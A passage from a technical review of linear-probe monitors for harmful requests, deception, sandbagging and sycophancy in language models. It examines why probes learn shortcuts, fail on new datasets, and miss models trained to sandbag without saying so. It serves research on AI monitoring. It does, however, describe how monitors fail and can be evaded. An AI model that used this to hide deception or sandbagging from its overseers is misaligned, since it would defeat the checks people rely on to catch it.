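It is less clear what that something is. Llorente-Saguer found that in his copies of the datasets, every AdvBench prompt ended in punctuation while almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed that punctuation before training. If Wang and colleagues' copies had the same difference, a probe that reads the last token could have learned to detect final punctuation, and the rewrites may well have kept it. Punctuation can't explain everything, though, because HarmBench prompts had no final punctuation in Llorente-Saguer's copies, and the probes trained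 on HarmBench failed in the same way.

The recovery after paraphrasing is also ambiguous. The earlier tests suggest that these probes often label unfamiliar prompts benign even when they are harmful, and such a probe would label the benign paraphrases correctly by default. Paraphrasing the *harmful* originals as well would settle this. If the probe missed those paraphrases, it was mostly relying on the original wording.

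The rewrites are another test set with only one class, so they have the same threshold problem. Suppose Alpaca prompts score about −5, rewrites about 1 and harmful originals about 5. With the threshold at 0, the probe flags every rewrite, even though it scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A threshold of 3 would classify them all correctly. The AUROC for originals against rewrites would show whether something like this happened.

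A larger issue is that harm and phrasing were almost perfectly confounded in the training data, much like truth and the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of general instructions, and nobody wrote them to match the phrasing of AdvBench or HarmBench. Training therefore did little to favor harm over phrasing as the feature the probes learned.

Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm", because other choices of probe didn't help. On the rewrites, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the original classifier. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval failed on AdvBench at the first, middle and last layers, and also on models without instruction tuning. But all these variants learned from the same kind of data, so their shared failure is weak evidence of what a probe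 would learn from better data.

They also plot the activations in two dimensions and find that the harmful prompts and the rewrites overlap. Such a plot shows only the two directions with the most variation, whereas a probe can use any direction, including one where the activations vary little overall but differ consistently between harmful and harmless prompts.

A similar experiment on another concept suggests that the training data matters a great deal. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. A standard linear probe wrongly labelled 94.5% of ordinary prompts in benchmark format as tests. The error fell to 7.2% when the probe, still linear, was trained on data that varied the format independently of the context.

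### Alarming words in harmless questions

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger words by running their probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, which use dangerous-sounding words in harmless ways, such as a programmer's question about killing a process. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of these prompts.

Individual words probably explain some of these errors, but the result doesn't show how many. XSTest's safe prompts may also resemble harmful ones because they are short "how to" questions. XSTest's unsafe prompts use the same words, so testing the probe on them would have shown whether it scored harmful prompts any higher.

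Tsatsos's probes were trained on prompts where alarming words appeared in both classes, but they still made similar mistakes on other prompts. At the default threshold, they flagged 0 to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, 29 to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, and 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts. So the probes partly distinguish harmful prompts from ones that only sound harmful, but far too poorly to block requests automatically.

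More benign examples may not be enough to fix this. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms on harmless biology questions even though earlier work had already added a lot of benign biology text to the training data. He and colleagues blame how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens. Many monitors give the highest-scoring tokens most of the weight, so a single technical term can trigger the alarm. They instead average the scores of the several highest-scoring stretches of text, and during training they penalise isolated spikes in benign conversations. This improved detection at a 1% false positive rate, so at least part of the dependence on keywords in this case came from the probe's design.

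### Removing the words

Another way to test whether probes depend on keywords is to remove them. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. The paper concludes that the probes relied on surface features instead of meaning.

An AUROC below 0.10 means the probe scored the benign prompt higher than the harmful one in more than 90% of pairs. If stripping the prompts had removed all the signal, the AUROC would have been about 0.5, so the stripped prompts still differed in a way that the probe reliably detected.

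Removing the cue words could itself cause such a reversal. For example, if malicious prompts average 14 words and benign ones 11, deleting five cue words from each malicious prompt leaves an average of nine, making them shorter than the benign ones. A probe that had learned to treat both cue words and length as signs of malice would then rank the prompts by length alone and get them backwards. Broken grammar could have the same effect. Deleting the same number of words from both classes, or deleting random words instead of cue words, in equal number, would help separate the effect of losing the cue words from the damage done by deletion.

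Removing cue words can also remove the harm from a request. Without the word "bomb", a request for bomb-building instructions may no longer ask for anything dangerous. If neither class contained harmful requests, even a perfect harm detector would score about 0.5. This could explain the fall from 1.0 to 0.5, but not the further fall to below 0.10.

*The Illusion of Intent* also tests pairs of benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary, and finds further weaknesses. This test is cleaner because it leaves the sentences intact and the labels correct.

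*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studies probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, where the text often reveals the behaviour. For example, a system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model may discuss its plan to do so in its written reasoning. Filtering out this evidence reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

The paper then trains models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. Unlike the reversal in *The Illusion of Intent*, these values are close to 0.5, which suggests that the probes had almost no signal left to use.

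Even so, the activations may contain a signal that these probes missed. A model trained to sandbag may do so through a different internal mechanism than a model prompted to sandbag, so a probe fitted to one could miss the other. Training a new probe on the silent models would help test this.

### When relying on text is a fault

A probe for harmful requests has to rely on the text of the request, because that is where the harm is expressed. A good probe should use the wording to distinguish killing a process from killing a person. A probe is faulty if it responds to "kill" but ignores the word "process" or "person".

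A separate model that reads the prompt can also detect harmful requests, often better than a probe. Llorente-Saguer's probes caught 79.7% of harmful prompts on average at a 1% false positive rate. On the same prompts, the dedicated text classifiers Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard caught 93.2% and 99.6%. The main argument for the probe is then that it adds only about four milliseconds.

Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes as well as on what it writes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a test where the lie consists only of choosing a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions. That answer may look ordinary, so a probe that relies on telltale phrases will miss the lie. The sandbagging result of 0.51 is more worrying than the false alarms about Python processes, because developers wanted access to activations to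 catch cases like this.

However, it is hard to be sure that a text contains no trace of a hidden intention. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) compares answers from a model with a secret wish to do harm and a model with a secret wish for friendship, both instructed to appear helpful and honest. GPT-4.1, the best of the classifiers that were asked to judge the answers, separated them with an AUROC of only 0.64. Another method reached 0.88 using the probabilities assigned to the answers by a base model, which is trained only to predict text. A probe that succeeds where a language-model judge fails may therefore still be using subtle patterns in the text. That would be fine for a monitor, as long as the patterns also appear in the lies it needs to catch.

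A probe that responds to wording can also make the opposite error and flag an honest response as deceptive. A sarcastic remark, for example, can be literally false without any intent to deceive. *Position* (2026) tested the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on harmless sarcasm and recitation, and found that they often had high false positive rates.

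## When deception and truth probes fail on new datasets: shortcut or several concepts?

A deception probe that fails on a new kind of lie may have learned a shortcut, or the two kinds of lie may have little in common inside the model. The second case would be worse for anyone building a monitor, because the training set would need examples of every kind of deception, including kinds nobody has discovered yet.

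### High scores within datasets, chance between them

An August 2026 study tested probes on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It reused responses that Llama-3.3-70B had written in the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tests of that model. The study ran these responses through each smaller model and trained one probe on each of the three scenario datasets. The average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model, on held-out examples from the same dataset, and 0.468 over the 30 transfers to a different dataset.

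The worst transfer was from role-play to sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. All five probes usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. Reversing their scores would give AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but you would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to do that. The other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

The results show signs of a shortcut. Probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 within the sandbagging dataset, even in the 1B model. The sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers, while the role-play is free dialogue, so a feature that works in one format may represent something else in the other. The small models also wrote none of the responses, so their activations may not reflect an intention to deceive.

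None of this contradicts the AUROCs originally reported for the 70B model, which the August test reproduced exactly from the released scores. But *Did you lie?* reports a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the original detection rate at 1% false positives from at least 96% to 73.2%.

The choice of layer may explain part of the failure in the small models. The August test used a layer 27.5% of the way through each model, which is about layer 9 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a role-play probe on layer 15 of the same model. It scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the August test. The two tests kept different examples and processed the activations differently, so the layer may not account for the whole gap. But Poulis and colleagues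 also found that rankings were reversed in layers 4 to 10 of this model and not in its middle layers.

The layer can matter just as much in a large model. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested probes on lies in which Llama-3.3-70B denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows it. They trained a probe on instruction pairs, in which the same statement follows an instruction to be honest or deceptive. It scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

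That recovery is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that only checks for a denial scores 0.916 on this dataset. Nearly all the lies are denials such as "I do not know the answer", and most of the honest answers are not. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies with honest denials that used exactly the same words. The layer-40 probe scored 0.779 on these, and 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. Using a middle layer doesn't prevent failures on new datasets either. At layer 40, probes trained on one of six datasets averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others.

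Probes for truth and hallucination can also fail on new datasets. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones on seven tasks. The probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly to or from biology and mathematics. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied detectors for claims that a model makes up. A linear probe trained on one dataset, RAGTruth, had an AUROC of 0.51 on another, SQuAD.

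### The best evidence for each explanation

Dubanowska and colleagues also found a shortcut in RAGTruth, a dataset that combines question answering, summarisation, and turning structured data into prose (data-to-text). Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, against 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else therefore has an AUROC of 0.712, while three published detectors that use the model's internals scored between 0.704 and 0.746. One of them, ReDeEP, scored 0.732 overall but only 0.395, 0.636 and 0.577 within the separate tasks, so most of its apparent success came from telling the tasks apart.

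This shortcut can't explain everything, because identifying the task doesn't help when all the examples come from the same task. Linear probes trained and tested on one task still scored 0.64 to 0.69, but they scored 0.45 to 0.56 when tested on a different task. So they had learned something else that also failed to transfer, which could be a second shortcut or a real signal specific to the task.

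For deception, the strongest case for a shortcut comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who suspected that truth probes detect whether the model is following instructions. They took an existing recipe for training a probe on simple true and false statements and added questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer wrongly. They labelled answers by factual correctness, so an answer that complied with this instruction counted as false. They also added a third topic.

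They then tested the probes on personas such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Both the true answer and the persona's false answer followed the same persona prompt, so a probe could not infer the label from the prompt. The original recipe scored 0.885 and the new one 0.976, although neither training set contained personas. The instruction-trained probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored only 0.438. The new probe also scored 1.000 on the compliance test, but this result is less informative because its training data had been built to break the link that test examines.

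Compliance is evidently not the only problem. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on tests for compliance and two other suspected shortcuts, but scored 0.171 on the personas.

The best evidence for several concepts is that training on more varied data sometimes fails to help. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on a seventh, and performance dropped substantially. They then tried weighted sums of the six probes, choosing the weights with labels from the seventh task. If every probe contained the same truth signal mixed with its own shortcut, a good combination might have recovered that signal. The weighted sums still did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task alone. A more complex classifier with 16 small neural networks did no better.

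In that comparison, the probe trained on the seventh task can use that task's own shortcuts, so a probe trained on other tasks could fall short of it even if the concept is the same. Correctness also differs from honesty. A model may get a sum wrong because it miscalculated and a trivia question wrong because it never learned the answer. There is no obvious reason for one internal signal to cover both errors, but lying about either requires knowing the truth.

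Natarajan and colleagues provide evidence about deception itself, since the scores of their probes for different kinds of deception were sometimes negatively correlated. Al Zami and colleagues provide another example with false denials, which are lies because the model knows the answer. They built a "knowledge direction" by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. On identically worded replies, this direction scored 0.793, while three directions built from deceptive and honest role-play scored 0.712 to 0.721, no better than many random directions. But the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so their topics may have contributed to the result. The knowledge direction worked clearly on Mistral, only narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma.

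### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both explanations can be right. A model may have some truth directions that work almost everywhere, some that work in a single domain, and many in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
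- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien
- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong

They added a dataset of sycophantic lies that the model produced itself. They first asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions to learn its own answers, then repeated the questions with an invented expert who stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to agree with the expert, they counted the response as a lie. The honest counterpart used the same question and the same expert, who now preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. However, a model that defers to an expert such as a Stanford professor may have changed its mind instead of lying.

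The last dataset, called expectation-inverted, puts true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count the *true* statements as lies.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. Those same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. The inverted labels are the exact opposite of literal truth, so a probe that learned literal truth from them would rank ordinary statements backwards, which could explain the score below 0.5.

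Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But they used cross-validation, which tested the probe on new examples from the same domains, so the result doesn't show that the probe would catch a kind of lie missing from its training set.

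It also doesn't show that the domains share a truth signal. Suppose truth in domain A moves activations only along a direction u_A, and truth in domain B only along a perpendicular direction u_B. A probe with weights u_A + u_B would work in both domains, even though they share no truth direction. It would be useless in a third domain whose truth direction is perpendicular to both. Azizian and colleagues found something like this when they showed that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of seven single-task probes.

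Another possibility is that the joint probe follows what the prompt calls for. A request for a fact calls for a true statement, and an instruction to be dishonest calls for a false one. In both cases, Ying and colleagues label the statement that meets the request as honest. When a prompt demands wrong answers, however, von Klinski and colleagues label the true answer as honest because it is true. A probe that fully satisfies one definition would get the other backwards on such prompts, and no training method can resolve this disagreement about what counts as a lie.

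How well a probe works on a new kind of falsehood seems to depend on the model as well as the probe's training data. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues infer that later training moves sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in the model's activations. In Qwen models, the effect appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

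### When perpendicular probes agree

Azizian and colleagues call truth directions "orthogonal" because most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so directions with a cosine of 0.5 are much more similar than chance would produce. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, finds a cosine of about 0.5 between two deception directions and takes it as evidence of a shared component.

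Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to whether two probes make the same predictions, because it counts every dimension equally. A probe can have large weights in dimensions where the activations hardly vary, and those weights barely affect its scores. Ying and colleagues correct for this with the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / [√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which measures how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

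For example, suppose two probes have weights w_A = (1, 10, 0) and w_B = (1, 0, 10). Their ordinary cosine is about 0.01, so they are nearly perpendicular. If the three dimensions are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0.01 in the other two, the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.99 and the probes give almost the same scores.

Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe would transfer by comparing it with a probe trained on the target dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes explained 98% of the variation in AUROC on the target, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. For instance, the probe trained on definitional statements had an ordinary cosine near zero with the one trained on empirical statements, but its AUROC on empirical statements was 0.99.

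Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later proved why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the spread within a class. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, then AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are also balanced and the target-trained probe is close to optimal and separates them very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). The two quantities rise almost in step:

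| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The relationship held across three models and three subject areas, with an R² of at least 0.93. It was weaker for difference-of-means probes, with an R² of 0.79.

So low ordinary cosines are weak evidence for separate concepts, though this doesn't affect the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly. The Mahalanobis cosine doesn't explain those failures either. It measures how closely a probe's scores agree with those of a probe that works on the target, and close agreement would predict transfer even if both had learned the same shortcut. Calculating it also requires labelled target data, so developers can't use it to predict whether a probe will detect a kind of deception they have never seen.

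### Erasing directions one at a time

If general and specific directions both exist, it should be possible to remove one and see what is left. Concept erasure removes a chosen concept by editing activations so that a linear classifier can no longer recover it.

Ying and colleagues used two erasure methods. The first, INLP (iterative nullspace projection), trains a probe, scales its weights to a direction ŵ of length 1, and replaces every activation h with

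h − (ŵ · h)ŵ

The edited activations do not vary along ŵ, so the next probe must find a different direction. Repeating this gives a series of perpendicular directions.

They first ran INLP on all domains together. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% on insider trading, and the next few also worked across domains. After removing these general directions, and others shared by groups of domains, they ran INLP again within each domain. Most of the new directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

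*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes the second method, LEACE, as a single calculation that finds the smallest change to the activations that stops linear classifiers from recovering the concept. Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes for the others. These probes remained perfect on their own domains but now transferred to only some of the others. A model fitted to these results assigned most of the truth-related directions to groups of three to six domains, and fewer to all domains or to just one.

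INLP often fails to remove a concept completely. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), 32 rounds of INLP reduced AUROCs for answer correctness only to between 0.58 and 0.75 across five models, while another method, RLACE, reduced them to about 0.5 (chance). Some of the "specific" directions may therefore contain remnants of a general signal, although directions with a strong remnant should have transferred to other domains.

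A more serious problem is that a shortcut would also predict the labels in one dataset and nowhere else. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated statements may contain spurious features. Erasing a direction can show that it is specific, but not that it represents truth.

Steering provides some evidence on this question. Ying and colleagues added the directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much the model favoured the correct answer over a wrong one. Most of the specific directions helped, raising the difference in log-probability by 0.05 on average, whereas the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the odds by about 5% and 7%. The test also favours directions learned from facts, whereas the general direction includes variation related to sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest that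 the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific directions influence the answer. Such a sum could still be useful for monitoring.

### Fitting on role-play, choosing components with target labels

Yoo and Skapars ask whether a training set for one kind of deception already contains what a probe needs to detect another. Their training data are 231 role-play responses, and their three targets are sandbagging and two stages of an insider-trading scenario. In the first stage, the model reports on its trade and may hide that it used inside information. In the second, after the model has hidden this, someone asks it to confirm that it used no inside information.

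They calculate the principal components of the role-play activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They keep the first 100 and search for a small subset that transfers. The search starts with no components. At each step, it trains a probe on role-play for each remaining component, using the current subset plus that component, and keeps the component that most improves the AUROC on the target. It stops when no addition improves the AUROC by more than 0.001.

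The search selected 8 to 15 components, depending on the target. The resulting role-play probes scored 0.929 on the insider-trading report and 0.832 on sandbagging, compared with 0.706 and 0.606 for ordinary role-play probes. A probe trained on sandbagging itself scored 0.869 on sandbagging.

The probe's weights came only from the role-play data, but the search chose its components using labelled examples from the target dataset. Yoo and Skapars tested on a held-out fifth of the target examples, which guards against overfitting to individual examples but not to the dataset's quirks. They rightly call the result an upper bound. A search of about 14 steps tries more than 1,000 probes on the target, and Anthropic's sleeper-agent work showed that the best of 1,000 random directions can perform well. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the gain comes from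 the role-play data rather than from selecting among many probes.

The chosen components are also very different between targets. The subsets for the two insider-trading stages share no components, and only five components appear in the subsets for more than one target. Choosing subsets of the same sizes at random would produce about four shared components. One of the five mainly distinguishes talk of medical leave from talk of project status, a distinction with no obvious connection to lying. So the search shows that a suitable subset exists for each target, but it is weak evidence that a single subset would work for all of them.

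Their second method is more informative because it uses no target data. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described the difference, and rated how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars instructed it to give low ratings to surface cues. They kept the 19 components that were rated 6 out of 10, the highest rating given, in two separate runs.

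| Target | Ordinary role-play probe | Components chosen by GPT-5-mini | Components chosen with target labels | Share of gap closed by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

On the other insider-trading stage, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so it had little room to improve. The gain on the report supports the shortcut explanation, because it suggests that ordinary training gives weight to role-play cues that a better choice of components can avoid. The small gain on sandbagging is consistent with both explanations. These results come from one model and one training set.

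### Is there a common direction, and does training find it?

Luikham's results suggest that some kinds of deception do share a direction. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained on spontaneous lies, which the model told without instructions, scored 0.999 on instructed lies. Transfer the other way was weaker. A probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The gap was much wider for probes meant to identify the type of deception. Those trained on spontaneous lies identified all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions, but those trained on instructed lies identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

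A probe can transfer well between two datasets because they share a shortcut. Luikham's two datasets could share one, since GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios for both. In *Rift* (2026), a lie probe transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but it may have learned the template that all three used. The same concern applies to Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth, because four of them use the same prompt and were made the same way, by writing claims and then falsifying them.

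Al Zami and colleagues ran a stricter test, training a probe on five datasets and testing it on the sixth. These probes averaged 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset. Without the dataset of false denials, the average was 0.915. This is better evidence for a common direction than the joint training by Ying and colleagues, because the probe was not trained on any examples from the test dataset.

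| Study | Does a common direction exist? | Does training find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | not across tasks, for the correctness of answers | no, even with six training tasks |
| Ying and colleagues | one direction works in all the domains tested, but may be a sum of specific ones | only when every domain is in the training set |
| Yoo and Skapars | role-play data can support a good probe for each target, though perhaps a different one each time | not by default; choosing components without target labels helps a lot on one target and a little on sandbagging |
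| Luikham | partly, between instructed and spontaneous lies | mostly, and better from spontaneous lies |
| Al Zami and colleagues | across most of the lies tested in a 70B model | better with several datasets than with one |

The evidence favours the view that different kinds of lies in large models partly share a direction, which probes trained on a single dataset often miss. Shortcuts are a good explanation for many of those misses, because changing the training data or the choice of components can improve a probe's results on new data from the same model. They are a less convincing explanation for failures on false denials and sycophancy, where a probe may need information that it didn't need for other lies.

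## Why a probe follows the stronger feature, and how much contrary data it takes to change that

When a shortcut and a concept agree on every training example, the labels are equally consistent with both, but the probe usually learns the feature that moves the activations further. A little algebra shows why, and roughly how much conflicting data it takes to reverse the result.

### Why size decides

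Suppose that the shortcut and the concept each shift the activation by a fixed amount. Let m be the average activation, a the difference between having the shortcut and lacking it, and b the same difference for the concept. The four kinds of example are then:

| | Shortcut present | Shortcut absent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | m + a/2 + b/2 | m − a/2 + b/2 |
| Concept absent | m + a/2 − b/2 | m − a/2 − b/2 |

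The aligned examples are the top left, labelled 1, and the bottom right, labelled 0. Subtracting one mean from the other gives the difference-of-means probe, w = a + b. With the threshold halfway between the two classes, at m, a conflicting example that has the shortcut but not the concept scores

(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two vectors. The terms in a · b cancel, so the angle between the vectors makes no difference. If a is longer, the score is positive and the probe reports a concept that isn't there. The other conflicting example gets the same score with a minus sign, so the probe misses it.

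If the shortcut vector a has length 3, the concept vector b has length 1, and the two are perpendicular, an example with both features scores 5. An example with only the shortcut scores 4, and one with only the concept scores −4. The score depends on the squared lengths, so a shortcut that moves the activations three times as far as the concept does counts nine times as much.

Real activations also vary for other reasons. If we add random variation with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, we can compare this probe with an ideal one that uses b alone:

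| Test data | AUROC of the probe a + b | AUROC of the probe b |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned examples | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Half aligned, half conflicting | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Conflicting examples | 0.04 | 0.76 |

A developer who validates on held-out aligned examples would choose the bad probe, because it scores 0.99 and the good one scores 0.76.

Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights learns a weight vector that points in roughly the same direction as the difference of means. If the probe also accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction, its weight vector depends on the lengths of a and b relative to that variation.

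This qualification explains a result that seems to contradict the algebra. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets with two features and made the less predictive one larger, in some experiments 64 times larger. Neural networks with a hidden layer then relied on it too much, but linear models were relatively unbiased. The enlargement multiplied the feature's random variation along with the gap between the classes, so the gap stayed the same relative to the variation. A linear classifier can undo a 64-fold enlargement by dividing one weight by 64. The datasets also contained many conflicting examples, from which the classifier could learn which feature was more reliable, whereas a probe trained only on aligned examples has no such evidence.

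### A strength rating for each feature

In August 2026, the Redwood researchers who trained the classifier on Spanish code and English prose repeated the test with other features. They drew up 37 yes-or-no features, such as whether a passage is in Spanish, has an emotional tone or asserts something false. For each of 663 pairs of features, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote passages with all four combinations (a script added mechanical features such as capital letters), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the labels. The researchers trained classifiers on the passages that had both features or neither, then tested which feature the classifiers followed on passages that had only one.

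The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The main probe used the model's activations, averaged over the whole passage. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the model itself to classify the passages.

The margin of each win is the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats, so one extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. As with chess ratings, each feature has one fitted number, its feature strength s, and the expected margin between features i and j is s_i − s_j.

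To test the ratings, they left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths on the remaining pairs and predicted the missing result. For probes, the predictions picked the right winner in 96.5% of pairs and explained 85% of the variation in the margins. The figures for fine-tuned models were 92.4% and 74%. For probes, when one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third in 99.7% of cases.

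The algebra predicts this because the margin (|a|² − |b|²)/2 is the difference between two numbers that each depend on only one feature. A feature's strength should therefore be half its squared length. The probes' measured strengths closely followed how far each feature moved the average activation.

The algebra also predicts that reversing the pairing of the features shouldn't matter. If the positive class has the shortcut and lacks the concept, the probe becomes a − b, and the margin stays the same. Probes mostly behaved this way, but fine-tuned models sometimes did not. A model trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one trained to tell confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence.

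Language and leetspeak (writing "3" for "e", for example) were among the strongest features, and both change nearly every word. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference were among the weakest, and harmfulness was close to them. A safety probe could therefore easily learn an accidental difference in style between its two classes of training text instead of the intended concept.

Switching models is unlikely to help. On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe ranking had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings from four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. Choosing a different layer helped with some shortcuts, such as language, which was much weaker in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. That may be one reason truth and deception probes sometimes transfer better from middle layers. But lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference ranked near the bottom at every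 depth.

### Naming the concept or exaggerating it

Telling the model what to look for does little to help a probe learn a weak concept. When each passage was preceded by a description of the intended feature and an instruction to ignore everything else, fine-tuned models usually moved towards that feature, but the probe barely moved. The instruction changes the model's answer but has little effect on its activations over the passage, which are all this probe reads.

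A probe on the last token, where the model is about to answer, might respond better to instructions. In three other models, such a probe's ranking of features correlated at 0.86 to 0.89 with the fine-tuning ranking, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for a probe on averaged activations.

Making the concept more intense also did little to change which feature the probe followed. In one passage, every sentence was false, including a claim that Emperor Neptune VII had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic to drive the tides, but a classifier still sorted the passage by its flat tone, with odds of about 270 to 1. Across all the pairs, intensifying the losing feature moved the probe by 0.22 nats on average and reversed one of 663 contests. Clear wins had margins of 5 to 20 nats. Fine-tuned models moved by about 3.7 nats, enough to reverse many close contests.

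The probe hardly responded even when the passage was filled with lies, so lying may have rated low because the small model doesn't represent falsehood strongly in text that another model wrote. In the original passages, a single false claim was enough to count as a lie, and averaging over a passage dilutes anything that affects only a few tokens. If a lie shifts 10 of 200 activations, the average moves by a twentieth as much, and the strength falls by a factor of 400. Filling the passage with lies should remove most of that dilution.

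A larger model might do so more strongly. In Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety features gained strength under fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all, but they generally gained less with probes. Even the largest model tested here only read passages by Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that is lying may have a much stronger deception signal, so the ratings don't show how strong that signal would be in a model's own responses.

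There are other reasons for caution. AI agents did part of the work, carrying out experiments that a human had designed. The author is about 80% confident that the overall story is right, but thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong, and worries most about the synthetic passages, which nobody checked extensively. The ratings also partly failed when six features coincided, and an ordinary dataset may well have more than two features that match its labels.

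### How many counterexamples are enough?

If the shortcut can't be removed, the natural remedy is to add counterexamples, which are conflicting examples labeled according to the concept. The Redwood researchers found that the number of counterexamples mattered for both probes and fine-tuned models, but their share of the training set did not. If this holds generally, a developer with a huge aligned dataset needs no more counterexamples than one with a small dataset.

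The difference of means doesn't work like this. If a share p of each class consists of conflicting examples, the probe becomes

w = (1 − 2p)a + b

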